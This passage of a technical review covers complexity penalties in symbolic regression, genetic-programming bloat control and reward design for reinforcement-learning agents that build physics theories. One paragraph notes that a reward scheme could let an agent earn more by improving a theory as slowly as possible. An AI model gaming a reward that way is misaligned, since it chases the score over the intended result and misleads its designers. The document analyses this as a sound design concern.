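Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested these criteria on seven known formulas. For each, they generated 100 noisy data points and randomly altered the true formula until they had 100 variants that fitted the data better than the original, so a search rewarded only for fit would reject the true formula every time.

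One study compared AIC, a version of AIC with a larger penalty for small samples, BIC, description length, and an estimate of prediction error from repeatedly refitting each candidate formula to simulated data. Description length gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new data for six of the seven test formulas, and it generally chose the shortest candidates. Description length and BIC were the most likely to select the true formula. No criterion was best on every measure, but choosing by training error was almost always the worst.

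The setup probably made the task easier than a real search. The researchers gave AIC, BIC and description length the exact noise level, which scientists often have to estimate. They also made the competing formulas by replacing one branch of the true formula with a random one. Many of these were probably longer than the original, which favors a penalty on length. Still, description length didn't take much more computation than BIC, while the refitting method needed 200 new fits per formula.

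### Using description length in search and training

Some recent systems use description length while they search. *The program is still there* (2026) presents OMNIS, which looks for short programs that generate number sequences. It uses one code for all its program types, so their lengths are comparable. After finding a program that reproduces the data, it spends at least ten more seconds looking for a shorter one. A program counts as compressing the data only if its description is shorter than the data.

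Other systems also penalize complexity, but they set the penalty's weight by hand or by tuning. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) trains a model to explain observations with short programs. It multiplies the error of a k-step program by λᵏ, with λ set above 1. At λ = 1.1, an extra step must reduce the error by about 9% to be worth adding. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) uses a language model to propose equations and chooses the weight on length by testing on held-out data. These settings may work well, but they don't come from the description-length argument, which weights a nat of model and a nat of error equally.

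For neural networks, the difficulty is deciding how much information the weights contain. Common penalties add up the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2). In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out that a small weight can contain a lot of information in its digits. They encode each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000.

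One experiment compared description-length, L1 and L2 penalties on small networks that predict the next symbol in artificial languages, such as strings of matched parentheses. Each search began with a network that already solved the task perfectly, and a genetic algorithm then altered it. With the description-length penalty, the network for matched parentheses stayed at 113 bits, and its test error stayed within 0.1% of the optimum. With L1, it grew to 753 bits and its error rose to 7.5% above the optimum. With L2, it grew to 1,140 bits and its error rose to 10.7% above the optimum.

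The penalty also cut a hand-built network for addition formulas from 967 to 431 bits with almost no change in test error. But it cut too much from the network for a fragment of English, which shrank from 870 to 414 bits and then gave zero probability to some valid continuations. The search didn't have to discover a solution, so these experiments mainly show which networks each penalty preserves. At least one of the starting networks came from an earlier search with the description-length penalty, which may have favored that penalty in the comparison.

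Prequential coding measures description length without encoding the weights. The network predicts each new piece of data before training on it, and the description length is the sum of its prediction losses. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes this method as well suited to neural networks, where the number of parameters is a poor measure of effective complexity. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves an upper bound on a trained network's complexity that can be computed from the training run alone.

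Abudy and colleagues had to use a genetic algorithm because their penalty changes in jumps, and gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, needs a score that changes smoothly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a smooth penalty for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In theory, the best achievable total comes within a fixed amount of the best possible compression as the network's resources grow.

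In one test of the penalty, networks had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. A network with hand-set weights needed about 870 bits and was right on every test string longer than those in training. Training from random weights with the same penalty produced a network that needed 2.8 million bits. It fitted all the training data but was right on only 60% of the longer strings, compared with 56% for a network trained without the penalty. The simple solution had a much better score, but gradient descent didn't find it.

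## How can a search be made to prefer small models?

A complexity penalty helps only if the search finds the models the penalty favors, and gradient descent failed to find them in the odd-or-even experiment. In genetic programming, a designer can favor small models by discarding large programs, making them less likely to become parents, or shortening the formulas that remain at the end.

### Limits on size and depth

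The simplest method is to limit the number of nodes or levels in a tree. John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, suggested a version in which the computer discards any new child that is too large and replaces it with the better of its two parents.

Someone has to choose the limit, usually without knowing how large the solution is. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, report a rule of thumb: estimate the size of the smallest program that could solve the problem, then add 50% to 200%. Other systems adjust the limit during the run. In one set of experiments that the survey cites, adjustable limits on depth gave smaller and more accurate models than limits on size.

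A size limit bounds the computation a search needs and, by the argument in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, may also reduce overfitting. But it doesn't make the search prefer smaller programs among those it allows. With a limit of ten nodes, 2x + x − x is as acceptable as 2x. Koza's replacement rule may even favor large programs, because a parent close to the limit has many oversized children, and each time one is discarded, the parent can survive unchanged.

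### Charging for every node

Linear parsimony pressure subtracts a charge from each program's fitness before the search chooses parents:

adjusted fitness = f − c·s,

where f is the original fitness, s is the size and c is the charge per node. Dabhi and Chaudhary describe what goes wrong at either extreme. If c is very low, programs keep growing, and if it is very high, the search produces tiny programs that solve nothing.

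The size-evolution equation from earlier gives a value between the two. It implies that expected growth is zero when size has no covariance with the fitness used for selection. With the charge included, that covariance is

Cov(s, f − c·s) = Cov(s, f) − c·Var(s),

where Var(s) is the variance of program size. It is zero when

c = Cov(s, f) / Var(s).

*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) proposed recalculating c during the run. In the population of four programs used earlier, the covariance of size and fitness is 3.75 and the variance of size is 31.25, so c is 3.75 / 31.25 = 0.12.

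| Size | Fitness | Charge | Adjusted fitness | Product of deviations from the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | (−7.5) × (−0.1) = 0.75 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | (−2.5) × 0.3 = −0.75 |
| 15 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 × (−0.3) = −0.75 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 |

The products add up to zero, so the covariance is now zero. As a check, the expected size of a parent is (5 × 1.4 + 10 × 1.8 + 15 × 1.2 + 20 × 1.6) / 6 = 12.5, the same as the current average. Without the penalty, it was 13.75.

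This value of c is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, so adjusted fitness measures how well a program does for its size. The 10-node program now ranks first, ahead of the 20-node program with the highest original fitness.

The formula also shows why a fixed penalty only partly controls program size. In the next table, the four sizes stay the same, but the gap in fitness between the smallest and largest programs narrows, as it might when a population converges.

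| Fitness of the programs with 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes | Next average size, no charge | Next average size, c = 0.12 | Charge needed for zero growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 3, 3, 4.5 | 14.4 | 13.75 | 0.18 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 13.75 | 12.5 | 0.12 |
| 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 | 13.1 | 11.25 | 0.06 |

A penalty of 0.12 is too weak in the first row and too strong in the last. If the designer tuned it on the middle row, programs would grow before that point and shrink after it.

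### Choosing a target size

Zero growth isn't always desirable, since a search that starts with tiny programs needs room to build larger ones. The same algebra works for any target. If the designer wants the average size to change by Δ in the next generation, the charge is

c = (Cov(s, f) − Δ·mean(f)) / (Var(s) − Δ·mean(s)).

Lowering the four programs' average size from 12.5 to 12 makes Δ −0.5 and c 5.25 / 37.5 = 0.14. Poli and McPhee also tested moving targets, which let programs grow in some phases and forced them to shrink in others. They report tight control of the average size throughout. HeuristicLab, an open-source optimization package, has included code for a slightly more general penalty, c·sᵏ, which uses Cov(s, sᵏ) in place of the variance. By default k is 1, which gives the original method.

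The guarantee covers only the average size, and only in expectation. It also assumes that a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its adjusted fitness. Tournament selection breaks this assumption because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the four programs competed in tournaments of seven, drawn with replacement, the 10-node program would win 87% of them and the expected size of a parent would be 11.2 nodes. Replacing fitness with the expected number of times each program is selected, as before, corrects for this, but makes the right penalty harder to find.

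A more serious problem appears when nearly every program is perfect. Suppose 499 programs have 1,000 nodes and a score of 64, and one damaged program has 500 nodes and a score of 63. The formula gives c = 0.002, so all 500 programs have an adjusted fitness of 62. The average size is no longer expected to grow, but only because the damaged program is now as likely to reproduce as each perfect one. The perfect programs also keep the bloat they have accumulated, unless the designer sets a target size below the current average.

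Keeping the average model size steady does not prevent overfitting. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* describes a method that adjusts the parsimony pressure to reduce overfitting. It monitors the correlation, across the whole population, between fitness on the training data and fitness on a separate validation set. The method is based on the assumption that controlling length will reduce overfitting, but Dabhi and Chaudhary cite evidence that excess length and overfitting are independent, so fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

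### Breaking ties

Lexicographic parsimony pressure compares fitness first and size only when two programs are equally fit. It needs no coefficient and never sacrifices fitness for a smaller program. This makes it well suited to removing inert code. It prefers 2x to 2x + x − x, but not to 2x + 0.001x², which fits slightly better. On noisy data with continuous errors, exact ties between different formulas may be rare. Rounding the errors can create more ties, but the designer then has to choose how coarsely to round.

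*Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analyzes the rule mathematically in the simple one-program search that Lissovoi and Oliveto describe. In MAJORITY, one of its two test problems, a tree earns a point for each variable that appears at least once and at least as often as its opposite. Many leaves may be redundant, because a variable needs to appear only once if its opposite is absent.

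If the search breaks ties in fitness by choosing the smaller tree, it prunes efficiently when the tree has many redundant leaves and improves fitness easily when it has few. About a third of edits are deletions, so if 900 of 1,000 leaves can each be removed without lowering fitness, roughly 30% of single edits remove one of them, and the search accepts each of these edits. As the search removes redundant leaves, fewer edits go to pruning and more reach useful parts of the tree.

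The same analysis found only modest bloat without the tie-breaking rule, and the search was efficient with or without it. The analysis also suggests controlling size by making deletions more likely than insertions. But the score on these problems depends only on which symbols the tree contains and in what order, so the results may not carry over to formulas with nested operators. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) proves that lexicographic pressure can block progress on a variant of MAJORITY.

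### Tournaments on size and random rejection

A double tournament somewhat favors smaller models even when fitness differs. The search runs two ordinary tournaments on fitness, then compares the two winners by size and picks the smaller one as the parent with a fixed probability, such as 70%.

In the four-program population, ordinary tournaments of two give an expected parent size of 15.3. Adding a final that the smaller program wins 70% of the time lowers this to 14.3. Even if the smaller program always wins, the expected size is 12.7, slightly above the current average, so the method slows growth here but doesn't stop it. But it doesn't need a common scale for fitness and size, so nobody has to decide how much extra fitness justifies an extra node.

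The cruder Tarpeian method gives a very low fitness to a random portion of the programs that are larger than average, without running them. In a large population with equal numbers of the four programs, rejecting 40% of those above the average would keep the expected size at 12.5 under fitness-proportional selection. The search would also avoid evaluating a fifth of the population. Dabhi and Chaudhary note that the method doesn't require an estimate of the solution's size, but becomes too aggressive if the rejected portion is large, because it rejects programs regardless of how good they are. *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (Poli, 2010) applies the size-evolution equation to this method too.

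### Selecting on fit and size together

A search can also use the Pareto front to choose parents, instead of only reporting it at the end. Programs on the front get rank 1. The search sets them aside, finds the front among the remaining programs, gives the programs on that front rank 2, and so on. Programs with better ranks are more likely to become parents.

In the four-program population, the 10-node program dominates the 15-node one because it is smaller and both have a fitness of 3. The 10-node program and the remaining two all have rank 1, so they are tied. NSGA-II, a common method, breaks such ties in favor of programs that are far from their neighbors on the front, which keeps a range of sizes in the population.

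*From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* gives a typical configuration, using the program Operon. Operon evolves 1,000 formulas for 200 generations and minimizes both node count and the negative log-likelihood. To choose each parent, it draws two formulas and takes the one with the better Pareto rank, or the more isolated one if they tie. Each formula can have at most 100 nodes.

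That limit exists because a very large formula can stay on the front just by fitting the data well by chance. A constant can also stay there for the whole run, because no formula is smaller.

Designers combine several of these methods. Luke and Panait (2006) compared nine ways of penalizing size on four genetic-programming problems, each combined with a limit on tree depth. They reported that a size penalty and a depth limit together generally control bloat better than either alone. They also distinguished methods that work well when tuned to a particular problem from those that work across problems with the same settings. The second group is probably more useful to a scientist with a new data set, who has no known answer to tune against.

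### How PySR handles complexity

PySR, the symbolic-regression library introduced earlier, mostly charges for crowding during the run. In the design Cranmer describes, the program tracks how many formulas of each complexity it has produced recently. It then multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows exponentially with this frequency:

adjusted error = error × exp(recent frequency of formulas with that complexity).

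If formulas of a given size become common, whether 3 nodes or 15, a new formula of that size has to fit better to win a tournament. This penalty encourages the search to explore simple and complex formulas side by side, so it limits bloat without specifically favoring small formulas. Users can also add an ordinary penalty per node and set a maximum complexity.

PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each complexity. To choose among them, it gives each one a score based on the next simpler formula on the list:

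score = −(change in log error) / (change in complexity).

By default, it picks the formula with the highest score among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest error. The steps for the ten measurements of y = 2x would be as follows.

| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.04 | 1 | 34.67 | none |
| 2.014x | 3 | 0.423 | 2.2 |
| x(1.947 + 0.0085x) | 7 | 0.412 | 0.007 |

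The lowest error is 0.412, so a formula needs an error below about 0.62 to qualify. The constant's error is too high, and 2.014x easily beats the formula with the square term. The rule works well here because the error drops sharply and then levels off.

The rule would fail if the search reached the ninth-degree polynomial. That formula has zero error, and 1.5 times zero is zero, so no other formula would qualify. A maximum complexity below 37 nodes would prevent this. Because the rule compares errors on the data used for fitting, it depends on the size limit or the user's judgment to exclude formulas that fit the noise.

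### Size and accuracy on recent benchmarks

Researchers often compare symbolic-regression programs on SRBench, a collection of physics equations, dynamical systems and data sets with no known formula. *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (Chu, Vishwanath and Ganesh, 2026) presents LEE, a system that uses a neural network to propose and revise formulas. The paper reports that LEE's formulas have about 8 to 11 nodes after algebraic simplification, while those from the strongest programs designed mainly for accuracy, including Operon and GP-GOMEA, have 20 to 90. It claims progress at the low-complexity end of the Pareto front rather than the best accuracy overall.

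LEE ranks candidates by R² − 0.002 × nodes, so an extra node has to explain another 0.2% of the variation in the data to justify its penalty. On the ten measurements, the ninth-degree polynomial raises R² by 0.012 over 2x, but its 34 extra nodes add a penalty of 0.068, so 2x ranks higher. LEE also limits how many candidates of similar complexity it keeps, which preserves both short and long formulas, much as PySR's crowding penalty does.

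The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Chu and colleagues took the other programs' results from published sources, and those programs had different goals and search methods. Operon might also return much shorter formulas if it ranked them by LEE's rule. The penalty of 0.002 per node is a setting that doesn't depend on the amount of data. A six-node term that explains 0.1% of the variation improves the fit by 0.001 but adds a penalty of 0.012, so LEE's rule rejects it whether there are a hundred data points or a million. BIC and description length would accept such a term if it were real and there were enough data.

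In Aldeia's experiments, fitting constants better made formulas more accurate but came with trade-offs in running time and length. Aldeia then tried simplifying formulas during the search. The program stores branches it has already seen, uses a hash to find those with nearly the same predictions, and substitutes the simpler one. The resulting models were smaller and more accurate. Dabhi and Chaudhary warn that simplification can make a population settle too early on a poor answer, so this result may depend on how the rest of the search keeps the population varied.

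### Pruning the finished formula

A designer can also leave the search unchanged and simplify the formulas it finds. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* introduces Fisher-geometric pruning, which identifies constants that a formula doesn't need and removes the structure attached to them. The method is named after Fisher information, which is also used in calculating description length, to set how finely each constant is rounded.

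Some constants cannot be determined at all. In θ₁θ₂x, doubling θ₁ and halving θ₂ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the method can set one of them to 1. Others have a definite best value that is statistically close to a simpler one. To test whether a constant could be zero, the method calculates

d² = θ̂² / Var(θ̂),

where θ̂ is the fitted value and Var(θ̂) is its estimated variance, obtained from the Fisher information. If d² is below 16, meaning that the constant is within four standard errors of zero, zero becomes a candidate. In x(a + bx), fitted to the ten measurements, d² is about 0.3 for b and 220 for a, so only b is a candidate for removal.

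Values other than zero can also simplify a formula. One test problem starts from a formula with the unwanted term e^(θ₆x + θ₇). Setting θ₆ to zero leaves the constant e^(θ₇), but sending θ₆ to minus infinity removes the whole term when x is positive. The method also tests whether two constants could be equal, or equal with opposite signs.

The threshold of 16 is deliberately loose, because the test only proposes changes. The procedure is:

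1. Fit the formula and list the candidate changes.
2. Apply each change, merge any leftover constants and refit.
3. Estimate the error by cross-validation, which divides the data into eight parts and predicts each part from the other seven. Reject a change if the error rises by more than 10%.
4. Among the remaining changes that cross-validation can't clearly separate, choose the one with the lowest BIC.
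5. Repeat until no change passes.

The researchers first tried this on ten formulas with known unnecessary parts. In seven, the true formula was a special or limiting case of the starting formula, so pruning could in principle recover it. They used 100 data points, two noise levels and 30 random repetitions of each case. A recovery counted only if the pruned formula could reproduce the true one almost exactly and had no more constants than it needed.

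Fisher-geometric pruning recovered the true formula in 47% of runs on average. A version that could only set constants to zero recovered it in 15%, although both versions kept a formula that could represent the true one in 74% of runs. The zero-only version therefore usually kept the parts it needed but couldn't remove all the others. The next table compares the full method with four alternatives across the 14 combinations of problem and noise level.

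| Alternative | How it differs | Median lead of the full method in recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero only | Can only set constants to zero | 33 percentage points |
| Least sensitive | Tests only the constant most involved in the direction that affects predictions least | 40 points |
| Smallest coefficient | Removes small constants with no statistical test | 47 points |
| BIC only | Accepts changes by BIC, without cross-validation | 0 points |

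The second alternative, removing whatever affects predictions least, gave poor results. Changing a constant can strongly affect predictions even when the constant's best value is zero. A small coefficient isn't a safe guide to what to remove either, because its size depends on the units of the variable it multiplies.

The tie with BIC suggests that cross-validation adds little when the starting formula is moderately complex and contains the true formula. Cross-validation mattered more in one of the three problems where no version of the formula was exactly right. Removing an unstable fraction from that formula made BIC worse by about 80, so BIC would have strongly favored keeping it. But removing it also reduced the cross-validated error from about 2.5 to 0.02. The fraction fit the full data set closely, but its constants changed whenever the researchers refitted it to part of the data.

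The researchers then pruned every formula on the final Pareto fronts of six Operon runs. The targets were two artificial functions with ten inputs each, only five of which affected the output. The researchers measured error against the true function, without noise.

| Function and data | Pruned formulas that became more accurate | Median reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| First function, 100 points, noise 0.5 | 70.0% | About 50% |
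| First function, 100 points, noise 1 | 83.9% | About 50% |
| First function, 100 points, noise 13.6 | 95.7% | About 50% |
| Second function, 50 points, noise 1 | 49.2% | Almost none |
| Second function, 100 points, noise 1 | 72.2% | 32.8% |
| Second function, 1,000 points, noise 1 | 91.5% | 15.0% |

These percentages cover only formulas that the method changed. They are good evidence that evolved formulas contain removable parts that harm prediction, even when the search selected for small size throughout. However, each row comes from a single run, and formulas from the same front are often related, so the exact figures could change with another run.

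On these formulas, the full method had a clearer advantage over BIC. In five of the six runs, it more often gave a result that was better on size or error and no worse on the other, and in the sixth the two were almost level. But with only 50 points, two cruder methods did better than the full method. On both measures combined, the zero-only version beat it for 20 formulas and lost for 9, and removing the smallest coefficients beat it for 27 and lost for 13. With so little data, a wider choice of changes may give the full method more chances to accept a bad one.

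Pruning is also slow, because every candidate change requires several new fits. Running time grew roughly as the number of constants to the power 3.6, so a formula with twice as many constants takes about 12 times as long. The researchers therefore recommend pruning a short list of finished formulas rather than every formula in every generation. Pruning also makes one change at a time and never undoes one, so an early mistake can rule out a better result.

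Fisher-geometric pruning would not shorten 2x + x − x, because the unnecessary x − x contains no constant to test. The researchers left ordinary algebraic simplification out of their experiments to measure the effect of pruning separately, but they suggest using it before or after pruning.

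## How do reinforcement-learning agents that build scientific theories charge for complexity?

An agent that builds a scientific theory by reinforcement learning usually makes one edit at a time, as AutoREC's agent does with circuits. Its designer has to decide how much to penalize each extra part and when to apply the penalty.

Two older systems penalized complexity in different ways. In 2019, Zhu, Ng and Chen trained an agent to draw causal graphs, which show which variables influence which, and used BIC to set the penalty for each extra arrow. MnasNet, which Google researchers introduced in 2018 to design neural networks for phones, penalized running time instead. Its reward was a network's accuracy multiplied by (running time / target time)^−0.07. A network that takes twice as long therefore gets the same reward if it is 5% more accurate, roughly the gain MnasNet's designers had seen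 from doubling the time.

More recent agents in particle physics use charges of their own.

### A fixed charge per particle

Wojcik, Eu and Everett (2024), in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Exploring BSM Model Spaces*, describe an agent that adds particles to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and forces. (BSM means "beyond the Standard Model".) The agent's main task is to explain why the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, appeared slightly more magnetic than the Standard Model predicts. It can add or delete hypothetical heavy particles and adjust their masses and couplings, the numbers that set how strongly particles interact. A theory s with n new particles scores

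K(s) = log [L(data | s) / L(data | Standard Model)] − k·n,

with k = 0.5. The Standard Model itself scores zero.

The researchers compare this penalty to AIC's, but it is much lower. On this scale, AIC's penalty is 1 for every free parameter. Each new particle has at least four: its mass and its couplings to the electron, the muon and the tau. A theory with two new particles and a coupling between them therefore has at least nine parameters, so its penalty would be at least 9 under AIC, compared with 1 under K. Explaining the muon discrepancy completely gains about 9.05, so AIC's penalty would cancel nearly all of the gain.

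A physicist might count fewer parameters, because some of the couplings don't improve the fit. The couplings to the electron only have to be small enough to avoid conflict with other experiments. The agent typically set them near 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵, although far smaller values would have fitted equally well. A penalty per particle creates no incentive to reduce them.

Wojcik and colleagues found that the choice of k made little difference up to 1. The rule for ending an episode probably explains why. An episode succeeds when K reaches 9 − 2k, which is 8 for k = 0.5. They chose this threshold because they knew the size of the muon discrepancy and knew from earlier work that two particles could explain it. To reach it, a theory with n particles needs a log-likelihood gain of

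9 + k(n − 2).

Two particles require a gain of 9 for any k. Three require 9.5 when k = 0.5, which is more than can come from resolving the muon discrepancy, so the third particle would also have to improve the fit to other measurements. It would have to do so for any k above 0.05.

Only six of the 7,055 particle combinations that the rules allowed appeared in the agents' successful theories. Two of these use a known mechanism, and the other four use one that was new, as far as the researchers knew. All six combinations have two particles, but this isn't strong evidence that the complexity penalty finds the right number, because the researchers set the threshold with two particles in mind.

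### Paying for a new best score

The agent earns a reward of 100 for a successful theory and a smaller one each time it beats its best score so far in the episode. Wojcik and colleagues tried three versions of the smaller reward. In the first, an agent that reaches a new best score above zero earns that score plus the improvement over its previous best. Jumping from 0 to 8 in one step earns 8 + 8 = 16, but climbing there in eight steps of 1 earns 44. They recognized that an agent might exploit this by improving a theory as slowly as possible.

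The other two versions give a fixed reward for each milestone the agent passes, such as a score of 1, 2 or 3, so every route from the same starting point to a successful theory earns the same total reward. The agent performed about equally well with all three versions.

Because the score includes a penalty for particles, the agent can earn a reward for simplifying a theory partway through an episode. For example, a theory with three particles, one of them useless, and a log-likelihood gain of 9 scores 7.5. Deleting the useless particle raises the score to 8 and completes the episode. AutoREC's intermediate rewards give no such signal. Wojcik and colleagues' agent also cannot gain reward by repeatedly adding and deleting the same particle, because returning to a previous best score earns nothing. But milestones make the signal coarser. A deletion that raises the score from 6.2 to 6.7 earns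 no reward because it passes no milestone.

### Targets that tighten during training

*Towards AI-assisted Neutrino Flavor Theory Design* (Baretz, Fieg and colleagues, 2025) presents AMBer, an agent that builds theories of neutrino masses. These theories use symmetries to restrict which interactions can occur, and extra fields called flavons to break the symmetries. AMBer chooses the flavons and how each particle behaves under the symmetries. Physics software then counts the theory's free parameters and fits them to seven measured quantities. A theory with more than seven parameters can describe the measurements but hardly predicts them.

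For a valid theory, the reward is a weighted sum of up to three terms, divided by 10:

- The fit term is at most 1, which a theory earns when χ² comes down to a target. It falls to −4 at twice the target and approaches about −9 for very poor fits.
- The parameter term is log₁₀(target / n), where n is the number of free parameters.
- The group term favors larger symmetry groups. It applies only when AMBer can choose the size of one of the groups.

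In a search based on A₄, a well-studied symmetry, the fit term has a weight of 1 and the parameter term a weight of 7. Because the parameter term is logarithmic, going from 16 parameters to 15 adds 0.20 to the weighted sum, while going from 5 to 4 adds 0.68. The AIC and BIC penalties would fall by the same amount in both cases.

The targets become stricter as training proceeds:

| Quarter of training | Target for χ² | Target for parameters |
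|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 16 |
| Second | 100 | 12 |
| Third | 10 | 9 |
| Fourth | 10 | 7 |

Changing the parameter target doesn't change how much each extra parameter lowers the reward. Since log₁₀(target / n) equals log₁₀(target) − log₁₀(n), going from ten parameters to seven adds 1.08 to the reward in every quarter. The target does change which theories pass, because AMBer raises any reward above 0.1 to 1 and starts a new episode. A theory with ten parameters that just meets the χ² target gets 0.24 in the first quarter and passes, but gets −0.01 in the last quarter and fails.

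The χ² target does change the trade-off between fit and parameters. If any fit better than the target earns the maximum fit reward, lowering χ² from 50 to 20 adds nothing to the reward in the first quarter of training. In the last quarter it adds 2.7, enough to justify more than doubling the number of parameters. The schedule makes a good fit more valuable late in training, even as it requires fewer parameters.

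The average number of parameters fell during an A₄ run. The median χ² fell at first, then rose to about 50, which Baretz and colleagues attribute to the conflict between lowering χ² and using fewer parameters. In another search, based on a symmetry called T₁₉ that no one had used for this purpose, the agent started with few parameters and learned to add more.

In the A₄ search, AMBer found 733 theories with a χ² of at most 10 and no more than seven parameters, compared with 28 for a random search that evaluated the same number of theories. (These counts assume one of the two possible orderings of the neutrino masses.) The difference shows that the agent learned from its reward, but not how much the reward's parameter term contributed.

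One theory from the T₁₉ search has four parameters and a χ² of about 10, and another has five parameters and a χ² of 0.79. Their AIC scores are 18 and 10.8, so the second is clearly better by that measure. AMBer would give both a reward of 1 because both meet its pass mark, again assuming that a fit better than the target earns full marks.

The theory with five parameters has six flavons, while the other has three. AMBer penalizes flavons only through the parameters they introduce. If the symmetries prevent a flavon from interacting, it adds no parameters and therefore no penalty. Wojcik and colleagues' score instead penalizes particles but not their couplings.

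Passing AMBer's test is also weak evidence that a theory is true. The T₁₉ search found 6,439 distinct theories that met both limits for the same mass ordering, and nearly all of them must be wrong. AMBer's reward has no penalty for searching through millions of candidates. Baretz and colleagues present the theories as starting points for physicists to study.

### A bonus that favored one group size

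In a third search, AMBer could also choose the size N of an additional symmetry group, from 2 to 10. Without the group term, about 90% of the theories that met both limits used N = 3. To encourage more variety, Baretz and colleagues added

0.35 × (N − 2 − target)³ / 8,

and raised the target from 4 to 9 during training. Theories with N above 3 became more common, but the agent now leaned towards N = 5. The researchers suggest that a different schedule could spread the search more evenly.

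The formula always gives a larger group a higher value, so it can't explain the preference for 5 by itself. The preference must come from how this term interacts with the others and with the agent's learning. A designer therefore can't predict which theories an agent will favor by examining each reward term separately.

AMBer's reward also penalizes theories that leave particles massless when experiments show they have mass, and the penalty shrinks as a theory comes closer to giving them all mass. Baretz and colleagues note that this leads the agent to consider theories with more mass terms. The separate penalty on parameters then has to limit that growth.

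### Charging for proposals

*A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (Kumar, 2026) uses the Standard Model Effective Field Theory (SMEFT), which represents the effects of unknown heavy particles by adding interaction terms to the Standard Model. Each term, called an operator, has an adjustable strength. The agent chooses from 912 operators to explain 132 measurements, some of them invented for the test. The Standard Model alone has a χ² of 273 on these data.

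The agent proposes up to ten operators, one at a time. After each proposal, the program refits the strengths and keeps the new operator only if χ² falls by more than 2. The reward for each step starts with the fall in χ² and then changes as follows:

- It loses a small fixed amount, α, for the proposal.
- It loses a further amount if the proposal doesn't lower χ² enough.
- It gains a bonus if the theory reaches a target χ².

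At the end, the agent also earns a bonus for finding a set of operators that differs from its earlier successes.

Kumar describes α as a small penalty that favors theories with few operators. But the agent loses α for every proposal, whether or not the program keeps the operator. If it makes all ten proposals, it loses 10α whether the theory ends up with three operators or ten. The extra penalty for unproductive proposals even favors the larger theory, because the agent loses more for rejected operators than for accepted ones. α can favor small theories only if an episode ends early, but Kumar's estimate of 75,000 fits per training run assumes ten proposals in every episode.

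The limit of ten proposals and the threshold for keeping an operator therefore mainly control the model's size. The threshold is the same as AIC's for adding one parameter. If all 912 operators were useless and each were tested separately, about 143 would still pass by chance on average. The agent also cannot remove an operator that a later one has made redundant.

Training produced 26 very different theories that each lowered χ² by more than 100, most with roughly six to ten operators. The best lowered it from 273 to about 130. With 132 measurements, a correct theory with eight adjustable strengths would have an average χ² of about 124, so adding more operators would mostly fit noise.

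The bonus for variety doesn't favor small theories either. It depends on the overlap between two sets of operators, which is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either set. Adding two new operators to an old set of six reduces the overlap from 1 to 0.75 and earns part of the bonus, even if both passed the threshold by luck.

Other agents rely more on physical rules. *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) presents Albert, which generates whole particle theories. It discards those that fail three checks, such as a test of mathematical consistency, and rewards the rest according to χ². In the demonstration, χ² covers only the mass of the W boson, so the checks narrow the choice more than χ² does. But the checks can't exclude every unnecessary particle. A theory with an extra heavy particle that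 has no charges can pass all three, and if that particle barely affects the W boson's mass, χ² will hardly change.

### Which choices have researchers tested?

| Agent | What the agent pays for | How the charge changes in training | When it pays | Comparisons reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wojcik and colleagues | Each new particle | Fixed | Through each new best score | Values of k up to 1, and three versions of the intermediate rewards |
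| AMBer, by Baretz and colleagues | Each free parameter, on a logarithmic scale | Fixed price, tightening targets | Usually every five or ten steps | With and without the group term |
| Kumar | Each proposal | Fixed | At every step | None for the step charge |

These comparisons never remove the complexity penalty completely or test a scheduled target against a fixed one, so they don't show how much smaller the penalties made the theories.

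A study from outside physics did vary the weight on simplicity. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts. The reward is a weighted average of three scores between 0 and 1. The first measures whether the flowchart follows the drawing rules, and the second measures how closely it matches a reference flowchart. The third, called pragmatic quality, mostly measures simplicity. It averages 15 measures of complexity, including the number of nodes, the density of connections and the depth of nesting. An invalid flowchart normally gets a reward of −1.

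The next table shows the average simplicity score of the valid flowcharts. Both models had first learned from example flowcharts.

| Training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.794 | 0.807 |
| Equal weights | 0.934 | 0.923 |
| Simplicity weighted three times as much as each other score | 0.813 | 0.946 |
| Equal weights, no penalty for invalid flowcharts | 0.931 | 0.964 |

Rewarding simplicity along with the other two qualities made both models' flowcharts simpler. Giving simplicity more weight made Llama's flowcharts less simple. It made Qwen's slightly simpler, but their score for following the drawing rules fell from 0.888 to 0.812. Rombach and colleagues suggest that when one score dominates, the candidates that the training method compares may be too similar on that score to provide a useful signal.

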